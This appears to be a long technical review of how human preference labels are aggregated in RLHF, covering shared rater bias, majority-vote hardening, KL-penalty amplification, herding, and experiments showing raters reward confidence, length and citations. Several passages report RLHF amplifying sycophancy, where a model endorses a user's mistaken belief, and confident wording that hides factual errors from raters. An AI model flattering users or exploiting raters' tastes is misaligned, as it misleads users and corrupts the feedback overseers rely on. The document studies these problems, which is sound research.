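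Training a model on majority votes can work worse than training it on the uncombined labels. On a set of toxicity labels from crowdworkers, *REALM* (2026) reports 66.6% accuracy for a model trained on majority votes and 70.8% for one trained on the raw labels. The paper's method, which estimates raters' expertise while training the model, did best on all three datasets where raters varied widely in quality. It made almost no difference on a fourth, whose trained raters were about equally good.

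Dawid–Skene needs several raters to label the same item, and preference datasets often lack these repeated labels. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole and Agarwal, 2026) instead adds a measure of each rater's competence to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates it together with the items' scores. A competent rater's choices closely follow the differences in score, while a spammer's are nearly random. In the paper's experiments, the method was robust to spammers and to raters who deliberately gave wrong answers.

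### How closely crowds agree with experts

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues at Chatbot Arena compared visitors' votes with expert judgments. They selected 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge them. The students checked the answers with search engines and other sources, which took three to five minutes per contest.

*VisionArena* (2024) made a similar comparison for conversations about images, with PhD students as the experts.

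| Source | Voters and experts agree | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| *VisionArena*, ties excluded | 72% | 77% |

Experts often disagree with one another, so the crowd can't be expected to agree with them 100% of the time. Voters agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with one another, except in the contests with Llama-2-13B. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voters can also miss faults in code if they don't run it, so Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built BigCodeArena, a comparison site where people can run each model's program before they vote.

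GPT-4-Turbo also beat Llama-2-13B less often with Arena's visitors (81% of the time) than with the two experts (89% and 87%). Random mistakes would produce this gap because they pull a lopsided result towards 50%, but so would a mild preference, shared among visitors, for something in Llama's answers.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers with experts using MultiPref, in which two people from each group labelled each pair. In 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. In another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. Both groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order.

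Jha cautions that the identical rankings offer limited reassurance. Replacing experts with crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, which could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models. Jha estimates that if ten models were evenly spaced over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places. The identical rankings also matter less for training than the opposite choices do, because reward models learn from individual comparisons.

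Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether a crowd's votes are useful for choosing a reward model. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people, a number they chose partly to reduce the noise in individual labels. They measured how often nine reward models agreed with these votes, then used each one to train a copy of the same language model. Arena visitors cast 12,190 new votes on the trained models. The reward models' agreement with the original votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the trained models' ratings.

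On difficult prompts, a leading reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched only 66.6% of individual votes, but its ranking of 20 language models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking. People who think individual errors cancel would expect this result if much of the disagreement is noise.

However, the experiment used one set of Arena votes to predict another, so it would also have succeeded if visitors had the same bad taste. The benchmark's other half is better evidence that the crowd recognises quality, because it uses questions with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming problems. Reward models that better identified correct answers also tended to produce language models that visitors liked. The sample is small, and Frick and colleagues acknowledge that correctness and human preference do not always align.

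### Errors must not lean the same way

Developers can work around most of the jury theorem's assumptions. They can weight raters by reliability, use averages where there are no majorities, and compensate for weak raters by hiring more raters. The argument depends above all on raters' errors being independent, or at least not biased in the same direction. Raters who never see one another's votes may still make the same mistake because they have read the same books or followed the same instructions. Dawid–Skene weighting can't detect shared mistakes on its own, since it infers reliability from agreement among raters.

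Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a version of the theorem that allows for such common influences. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where something misleads them all. A majority of 101 raters will be right on nearly all of the ordinary prompts and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy will be about 80%, and adding raters will not raise it further. Each rater is right 62% of the time overall, and if errors were independent across all prompts, that would be enough for the majority to be right about 99% of the time.

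## The view that shared bias survives and grows

On the misleading prompts in that example, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Pessimists about preference labels think fame, confidence and surface appeal mislead raters on many prompts. They argue that a shared bias survives when developers pool labels, and that the later stages of RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the policy.

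Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about the strain of labelling distressing material, which might lead many raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They present it as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, but the same arithmetic applies to a preference for famous towns.

### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose n raters score an answer that names a famous place, and the developer takes the average. Across all answers of this kind, the scores are too high by b on average, and individual errors vary around b with variance σ². Any two raters' errors on the same answer have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of the average is then

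b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

This formula follows because expected squared error equals squared bias plus variance. Every rater's error includes b, so the average error does too. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing by n² gives the rest of the formula. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) derives a more general version that allows raters to differ in bias, variance and weight.

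On a ten-point scale, let b = 0.5, σ = 2 and ρ = 0.1.

| Part of the squared error | One rater | 100 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual mistakes, σ²(1 − ρ)/n | 3.60 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Correlated mistakes, σ²ρ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shared bias, b² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Typical error (square root of the total) | 2.06 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Hiring more raters nearly eliminates individual mistakes, such as misread prompts.

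Correlated mistakes are errors that many raters make about the same answer. Many people might wrongly believe that Florence has a direct train from some airport, which would raise its score, and that another famous town has no station, which would lower its score. Additional raters would repeat these mistakes, but additional prompts would help because the mistakes raise the scores of some famous places and lower those of others, so they partly cancel across the dataset.

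The shared bias, b, raises the scores of famous places in general, so neither more raters nor more prompts will reduce it. It is therefore the greater danger for a reward model, which learns from many prompts.

Using the median doesn't remove shared bias either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows that the same minimum error applies to the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which discards extreme scores. If every rater's score is half a point too high, all three will be half a point too high.

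Correlation also limits how much information a large workforce provides. In the formula above, n raters reduce the variance as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters would. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, a limit that *RoPoLL* (2026) derives for panels of model judges. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand raters are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the thousand would be equivalent to about 48 if they worked in five groups of 200 and their errors were correlated only within each group. However, they note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

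Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured the effect of shared bias in model judges by comparing 32 models with people on three tests of inference between sentences. The panel's estimate of how people would divide their votes was about as accurate as a sample of 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels, depending on the test. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above about four.

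A panel is still preferable to a single rater, whose typical error in the table is 2.06, well above that of any larger panel. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment with biased predictions and found that the crowd's average was not very accurate but still beat a typical member's prediction. Averaging preserves a shared bias without enlarging it, so the pessimists need another mechanism to explain why it would grow.

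### How majority votes harden a preference

Majority voting can make a group less accurate than its members. If 55% of raters would choose Florence although Mantua is better, a majority vote among 101 of them will be wrong about 84% of the time. Condorcet's theorem uses the same calculation to show that majority voting favours the better answer when most raters would choose it.

Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, observed this effect in a test that asked 95 online workers whether conclusions followed logically from two statements. Some conclusions were believable but invalid, or valid but hard to believe, and the workers got 63.7% of these wrong. The researchers drew random groups of up to 25 workers and took each group's most popular answer. Scores on these questions fell by about three-quarters of a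 standard deviation as the groups grew.

However, larger groups did better overall on nine other questions designed to trigger reasoning errors. Workers made many mistakes, but on most questions they chose different wrong answers, so the correct one still got the most votes. Vercammen and colleagues had expected systematic bias to be more common. Preference labelling is more like the logic test in one respect, because raters choose between two answers and their mistakes cannot be spread over several wrong options.

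Developers who collect several votes on each pair often keep only the majority's choice, which can make a mild preference look strong. Suppose many pairs set a famous answer against a slightly better obscure one, and 55% of raters favour the famous answer each time. A reward model trained on every vote learns a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If it is trained on the choices of 101-person majorities instead, the famous answer wins 84% of the labels and the gap rises to about 1.69, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

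Real panels are much smaller. MultiPref has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. In the example above, the gap would be 0.30 with three votes and 0.38 with five. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on MultiPref's combined labels and another on all the individual labels. On pairs where raters largely agreed, the first model gave the preferred answer a 79% chance on average, and the second gave it 67%. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. The difference was smaller on HelpSteer2.

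In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analysed the effect with a simplified mathematical model. In that model, training on the majority vote of m raters enlarges the learned weights roughly in proportion to the square root of m, while training on every label gives weights of the right size. Both methods keep the weights in the right proportion to one another, so majority voting exaggerates the importance of quality as well as fame.

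This weakens the pessimists' case. With five votes per pair, the reward gap grows by a factor of 1.9 for a 55% preference and 2.2 for a 90% preference. A developer could offset much of this growth by doubling the KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues also found that majority votes are more robust when the formula used in training does not match how raters actually choose.

Hardening is useful when the majority is right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* offers some encouragement here.

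In the 2026 paper's 39 datasets of human labels, majority voting tended to be underconfident, meaning the majority's choice was right more often than its share of the vote suggested. But those datasets have known answers, so the result may not carry over to questions of taste or to prompts where fame misleads raters.

A developer can avoid hardening by training on the vote shares, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does. This would keep the gap at 0.20, but training the policy can still widen it.

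### How training magnifies the gap

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) the starting model's probability and r(y) the reward. The developer wants the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. Adding a little probability to answer y changes the total at a rate of

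r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β

This rate must therefore be the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we divide Florence's probability by Mantua's, Z cancels, and the starting odds of Florence over Mantua are multiplied by exp(gap/β).

For a gap of 0.20, this factor is about 7 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.05. If the starting model suggests Florence and Mantua equally often, the trained policy picks Florence 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05, although only 55% of raters preferred Florence.

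The Bradley–Terry model makes exp(gap) equal to the raters' odds, which are 55 to 45, or 1.22. Training raises these odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the policy would match the raters' split, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the starting odds by 1.22¹⁰. Majority voting adds to this effect if the developer leaves β unchanged.

| Votes combined into each label | Labels favouring the famous answer | Reward gap | Factor applied to the odds at β = 0.1 |
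|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.20 | 7 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.30 | 20 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.38 | 43 |
| 101 | 84% | 1.69 | about 20 million |

Developers do use small values of β. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with β = 0.02. At that value, a gap of 0.20 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. This factor measures how strongly the objective favours Florence. But it depends on the scale of the rewards, and real training only approximates the ideal policy, so it doesn't predict how often a finished chatbot will recommend Florence.

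The result also depends on the starting model. If Florence is the starting model's answer only once in 10,000 times, multiplying the odds by 7 still leaves it very rare. Typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text, is more troublesome because it favours answers that the starting model already tends to give. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models this bias by adding α ln π_ref(y) to the reward. Substituting this into the formula for the ideal policy raises π_ref to the power 1 + α/β. With α = β = 0.1, the power is 2, so a familiar joke that was twice as likely as an equally good unfamiliar one becomes four times as likely. Lowering β to 0.05 makes it eight times as likely.

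Best-of-n selection can have a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this selection makes a trait more common if answers with the trait are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but the proof applies to any trait.

### Raters who see other people's choices

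The calculations so far assume that raters do not see one another's votes. If they do, they may copy early choices, including mistaken ones.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this with a music website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. The researchers randomly assigned some people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others could also see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

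The researchers divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Every song began with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts, so the researchers could watch the same songs compete eight times.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the download counts got a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity more salient.

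In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when songs were listed in order of popularity. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly in the worlds, and the songs it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

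In a later experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' popularity counts and showed the false counts to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Arena visitors have little opportunity to copy each other's votes, because they usually vote on two newly written answers that nobody else has judged. The same is true of any project in which raters work alone and cannot see earlier labels.

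Labelling would resemble Music Lab more closely if a reviewer saw a colleague's choice before approving it, or if raters discussed difficult pairs in a group chat. A rater whose pay depended on agreeing with colleagues would also have a reason to guess their choices and match them, even without seeing their votes.

Copying and shared bias are different problems. In Music Lab, a song could succeed in one world and fail in another, so copying mostly magnified early luck. Copying like this would increase ρ in the error formula, and the resulting mistakes would partly cancel across prompts. Copying would add to a shared bias if early votes already tended to favour famous answers.

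Fame can also expose raters to social influence even when they work alone and cannot see each other's votes. A rater who has heard of Florence but not Mantua knows something about what millions of travellers have chosen, much as Music Lab's participants knew which songs others had downloaded.

### When the argument fails

A bias can survive even if only some raters have it, as long as the others do not lean the opposite way. Suppose one label in five comes from a rater who is 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, while the other raters have no preference. The comforting answer then wins 53% of all labels instead of 50%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that this produces a reward gap of 0.12, which would multiply the odds of a comforting answer by about 3.3 at β = 0.1.

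Opposing tastes do cancel out, however. *Diverging Preferences* examined pairs on which raters disagreed and found that length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, with some raters wanting more detail and others less. Earlier research had found an overall preference for long answers, but the reward model learns only the average preference, which may be much weaker than many raters' individual tastes.

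The reward model must also be able to learn the bias. To favour famous answers on new prompts, it has to detect something that Florence, *Hamlet* and Einstein have in common. This seems feasible for a model that started as a language model and was trained on far more text about famous things than obscure ones. If raters made unrelated mistakes on different prompts, the reward model would have no general pattern to learn, though it might still memorise some of the mistakes.

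Finally, the bias has to outweigh any difference in quality. If Mantua is better by 1.0 and Florence's fame is worth 0.9, Mantua still leads by 0.1, and both majority voting and training favour the better answer. But at β = 0.1, the bias still reduces the factor by which Mantua's lead multiplies its odds from about 22,000 to 2.7.

When Shapira and colleagues scored answers to factual questions with public reward models, corrections of the user's mistake scored higher on average than sycophantic answers on most prompts. Answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

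Averages can be misleading when training is strong, though. Suppose the starting model gives famous answers half the time, spread evenly over ten of them. Nine would each beat the obscure alternative with 55% of the vote, but the tenth contains a glaring error and would get only 5%. The famous answers' average reward is about 0.11 lower than the obscure one's. With a very large KL penalty, training makes famous answers slightly less common. At β = 0.1, it almost eliminates the bad answer but makes the other nine more common, and the odds of a famous answer rise almost sevenfold.

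When answers are equally good, differences in quality can't counteract a shared bias. *Verbalized Sampling* points out that such ties are common in creative writing, where a prompt may have many good answers and even a weak preference for familiar ones can decide which the policy gives.

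## The view that popularity and style are useful information

Some researchers question whether a preference for the familiar is a bias, because familiarity may be related to merit. Florence is famous partly for its Renaissance buildings, so a rater who knows only that one of two Italian towns is more famous could reasonably guess that it has more of them. A rater who picks descaling instructions with headings over ones without may find them easier to follow. If such cases are common, a developer who removes all influence of fame and style from a reward model will lose information about quality and override some of what users want.

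### Predicting winners from famous names

In 2002 the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer described the recognition heuristic, a rule of thumb for comparing two options. Someone who has heard of only one of them guesses that it is the bigger, richer or more successful one. The rule works when success brings publicity. Newspapers write more about tennis players who win, so even people who barely follow the sport are more likely to have heard of them.

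Serwe and Frings (2006), in *Who will win Wimbledon?*, used the 2003 tournament to test the rule that a recognised player will beat an unrecognised one. When amateur players recognised only one of two opponents, that opponent won about 73% of the time. For laypeople the figure was 67%. In a second study the rule predicted 90% of people's choices, so they do seem to guess this way.

Scheibehenne and Bröder (2007), in *Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition*, pooled the answers of 79 amateurs and 105 laypeople. The player more of them recognised won 70% of the matches. Official rankings and expert seedings predicted the winners no better, but betting odds did. Herzog and Hertwig (2011), in *The wisdom of ignorant crowds*, compared five tournaments in the same way, excluding drawn football matches.

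| Tournament | Matches | Correct from name recognition | Correct from official rankings | Correct from betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon 2003 | 96 | 72% (amateurs), 64% (students) | 66–68% | 79% |
| Wimbledon 2005 | 127 | 68% (amateurs), 67% (laypeople) | 69–70% | 79% |
| Euro 2004 | 16 | 66% | 75% | 75% |
| World Cup 2006 | 37 | 84% | 70% | 95% |
| Euro 2008 | 21 | 60–69% | 57% | 64% |

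The football samples are small, but the tennis results are hard to dismiss. The typical layperson in the 2005 study recognised only 8% of the players, and could have predicted about 51% of the matches by using the rule where it applied and guessing elsewhere. The pooled list predicted 67%. People sometimes recognise a player for an irrelevant reason, such as a common surname or a publicised affair, but pooling largely cancels these out. The crowd's accuracy in this case comes from the leaning towards famous players that everyone shares.

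If a cue is right 70% of the time and a reward model has no other information, the model should score the option the cue favors ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85 points, higher. That is close to the weight of 0.9 that raters gave to fame in the Italian example. If fame were as informative about towns as it is about tennis players, and the raters knew nothing else, their weight would be about right.

Raters usually know more than the towns' names, though, because they have just read two answers describing them. Fame is also evidence only of whatever made the thing famous. Herzog and Hertwig point out that name recognition would be useless for predicting tennis players' shoe sizes. The traveller wanted Renaissance architecture, a railway line and few crowds. Florence's fame is good evidence of the architecture, but it also suggests that the crowds are large. There may also be a selection effect, since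 a chatbot that suggests Mantua instead of Florence may have chosen it because it fits the request.

### Style as something readers want

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found signs that some people reward longer answers because they want them, although length is an obvious candidate for a feature that raters reward without good reason. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people scored several models' answers to the same prompt and later commented in their own words. Of 1,396 participants, 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the software that searched the comments missed roughly four requests in five.

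Longer answers generally got higher scores, but participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight. On the fitted trend, someone who asked for brevity in every other conversation would give length roughly no credit. If participants favoured longer answers merely by reflex, their scores would probably not follow their stated wishes so closely.

Still, the median answer in PRISM had 57 words, so people who preferred longer answers there may not want 600 words. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. The study did not check the facts, so they may have been right or may have mistaken length for accuracy.

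Termignon and colleagues had the same difficulty with the French government's comparison site. On open-ended prompts, they find it hard to tell a bias towards long, confident or emoji-filled answers from users' real preferences. They add that voters may assume a faster answer is more reliable, which few people would defend as a judgement about the answer itself.

### Why raters disagree

Disagreements between raters can also help show whether style matters to people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues collected pairs on which raters chose different winners, leaving out those where everyone had at most a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers studied 100 of them from each dataset and arrived at ten causes of disagreement. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

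| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model claims it cannot do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
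| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output that raters miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command line and waited. Both are fair readings of the prompt, so a rater could prefer either without making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

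This is a problem for optimists who attribute disagreement to careless mistakes, because averaging cannot recover a single correct answer where there were two. Automated judgements also tend to hide the disagreement. A model judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

However, the finding supports the defenders of style less than it appears to. A study of disagreements will mostly miss any taste that nearly all raters share, because a shared taste produces agreement. The categories also involve judgement. When three of the researchers classified new examples, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of nearly 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

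### Labels without a settled preference

This view assumes that a label records something the rater wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not. They draw on two ideas from decades of research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question but has to reply anyway. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out.

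Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". They classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, a participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came to mind.

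Those percentages describe cases that the researchers picked for their inconsistency, so they don't show that most labels are meaningless. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared nearly identical exchanges across PRISM, about 20% of the pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, got broadly similar results on a much more serious question. They asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six choices in every session. People changed their answers about 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Most answers were therefore stable, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

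Close comparisons are more worrying, because salience can influence preferences that raters construct while choosing. A rater with no settled view about two equally good descaling guides may pick the one with headings because headings are easy to notice. The label will look the same as one from a rater who thought about it and wanted headings. Repeating the question may not reveal the difference, since a rater who is drawn to headings every time will answer consistently.

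Instability also does not always average out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters were more lenient, by about 13 points out of 100. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### A test for a spurious feature

To get further, both sides need a definition of bias that does not assume the conclusion. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it tells us nothing about quality once we know the prompt and the answer's other features. Writing R for the answer's true quality and E for an average, the condition is

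E[R | prompt, other features, this feature] = E[R | prompt, other features]

If knowing the feature does change the average, the feature is structurally relevant.

A feature can be correlated with quality and still be spurious. Suppose that 60% of the famous towns suggested suit the traveller, compared with 40% of the obscure ones. Suppose also that 80% of the towns that meet every condition in the prompt suit the traveller, compared with 20% of those that don't, whether or not the town is famous. Famous towns then do better overall only because two-thirds of them meet the conditions, compared with one-third of the obscure ones. A rater who has checked the conditions should ignore fame.

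Herzog and Hertwig did something close to this test with the Wimbledon data. Adding name recognition to the official rankings slightly reduced the forecasts' average squared error, from 0.212 to 0.204, but adding it to the betting odds raised the error from 0.158 to 0.161. Fame therefore added information to the rankings but was redundant given the odds, at least if the odds don't misprice players who attract unusual attention.

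The same feature can be spurious or relevant depending on which other features are on the list and which prompts and answers the researcher examines. Length is especially hard to classify. Lamparth and colleagues note that it contributes to quality through completeness but is also associated with hedging and flattery. Their test treats length as a single feature and will usually count all of it as relevant, including the misleading part. Some features cannot vary separately, since a ten-word answer is too short to contain fifty exclamation marks.

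The test also requires knowledge of R, which developers lack when they turn to raters, and it does not show how much weight a relevant feature deserves. Popularity may be a legitimate cue that raters trust too much, in which case the pessimists and the defenders of popularity are both partly right.

### Where the three views part

The most basic dispute is whether harmful leanings exist. Optimists expect raters to make mostly individual slips, pessimists expect errors in a common direction, and defenders of popularity and style think raters are using sensible cues and expressing real wishes. People who agree that a leaning exists may still disagree about whether training enlarges it and whether that would do any harm, since a policy that always follows a cue may be using good information or passing over better answers. Agreement among raters is consistent with all three views, so critics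 need evidence of quality that doesn't depend on the same raters' tastes. The last dispute is whether developers can remove a known bias. Removing the credit for a spurious feature should in principle do no harm, but removing all credit for length would also penalise completeness. Lamparth and colleagues argue that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature.

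## Do raters reward confidence, length and formatting?

Researchers test whether a preference is a bias in two main ways. Some do their own check of the answers and compare their findings with the raters'. Others change an answer's presentation but not its content, and see whether people's opinion of it changes.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

In an early experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*) had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides under different hidden instructions. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. A third was to use complex, technical language, and a fourth was to use short, simple words. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions changed the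 tone as intended.

Crowdworkers from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, then marked each text for errors. The three researchers checked 300 texts for each type of error to estimate the true rates. They left out texts in which the model refused the request, because the cautious instruction produced many more refusals. In the table below, an inconsistency is a text that misrepresents something in the user's request.

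| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |

For texts written with no special instruction, the crowd marked about one as false for every five that the researchers did. The ratio was one to eleven for assertive texts and more than one to two for cautious ones. The crowd marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, although the researchers found twice as many there as in the cautious ones. Complex language had little effect on the crowd's factual marks, so the effect of assertive wording wasn't simply a response to long words.

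The models wrote new text under each instruction, so the content varied. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The sample was also small. Three hundred texts spread over five instructions is about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the crowd's failure to find most of the errors.

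The problem seems to extend beyond a few gullible raters. In a related experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict of four people on each text, and they used a similar procedure here. An error goes uncounted under such a procedure only if at least half of the people who checked the text missed it. However, the procedure also makes the group look less perceptive than its members, because it leaves out errors that only one person in four noticed.

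Other crowdworkers scored texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered these scores the most, and factual errors much less. More assertive texts scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68, although raters may also see good answers as more assertive. Most raters won't notice when a confident answer is false, and those who do may still prefer it to an honest "I don't know".

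### Confident wording with the answer held fixed

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to isolating tone. Their participants saw a quiz question with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answer stayed the same, but the explanation described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came in three lengths, from a statement of about nine words to a paragraph of roughly 60 to 115. The 179 participants were Americans from Prolific, and each saw a given question only once, so nobody could compare versions.

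Participants trusted confident explanations more, whichever of three language models had written them. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the typical participant would rate the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time after long explanations and 57% of the time after nine-word statements, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% could easily be due to chance.

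Trusting a confident answer is sensible when the wording reflects the model's own confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports the defenders of surface cues, but only under that condition. In Hosking's experiment, the tone came from an instruction, and the raters still seem to have relied on it.

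The participants judged accuracy instead of choosing between answers, so the experiment explains how confidence could lead raters to prefer an answer but does not measure how often this happens. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions. The results are averages, so they show an overall tendency but not how many participants shared it.

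### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can also make an answer look reliable. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on a part of the Chatbot Arena site where the models can search the web. Visitors from 136 countries judged answers to their own prompts. The researchers used the method behind Arena's style-adjusted rankings, which adds features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates how many points each is worth.

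Answers with more citations won more votes. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. For the same increase in number on the study's standardised scale, supporting citations added 0.29 points and irrelevant ones 0.27. Either figure would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

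These are correlations between features of real answers, whose content varied along with their citations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also have covered more material. Still, if voters had been opening the links, supporting citations should have helped an answer much more than irrelevant ones. Voters did not reward citations indiscriminately. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, and the best-performing models were reasoning models, which cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. The average visitor contributed only about two conversations, too few to show whether most people favor answers with more citations or only some do.

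### Longer answers

Length had a larger effect on the same site. A standard increase in length added 0.33 points, which would raise a response's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 58%. On prompts that asked for a simple fact, it added 0.16 points, which would raise the chance to 54%. Voters favored length less where extra detail was of little use, which suggests that part of the preference is reasonable.

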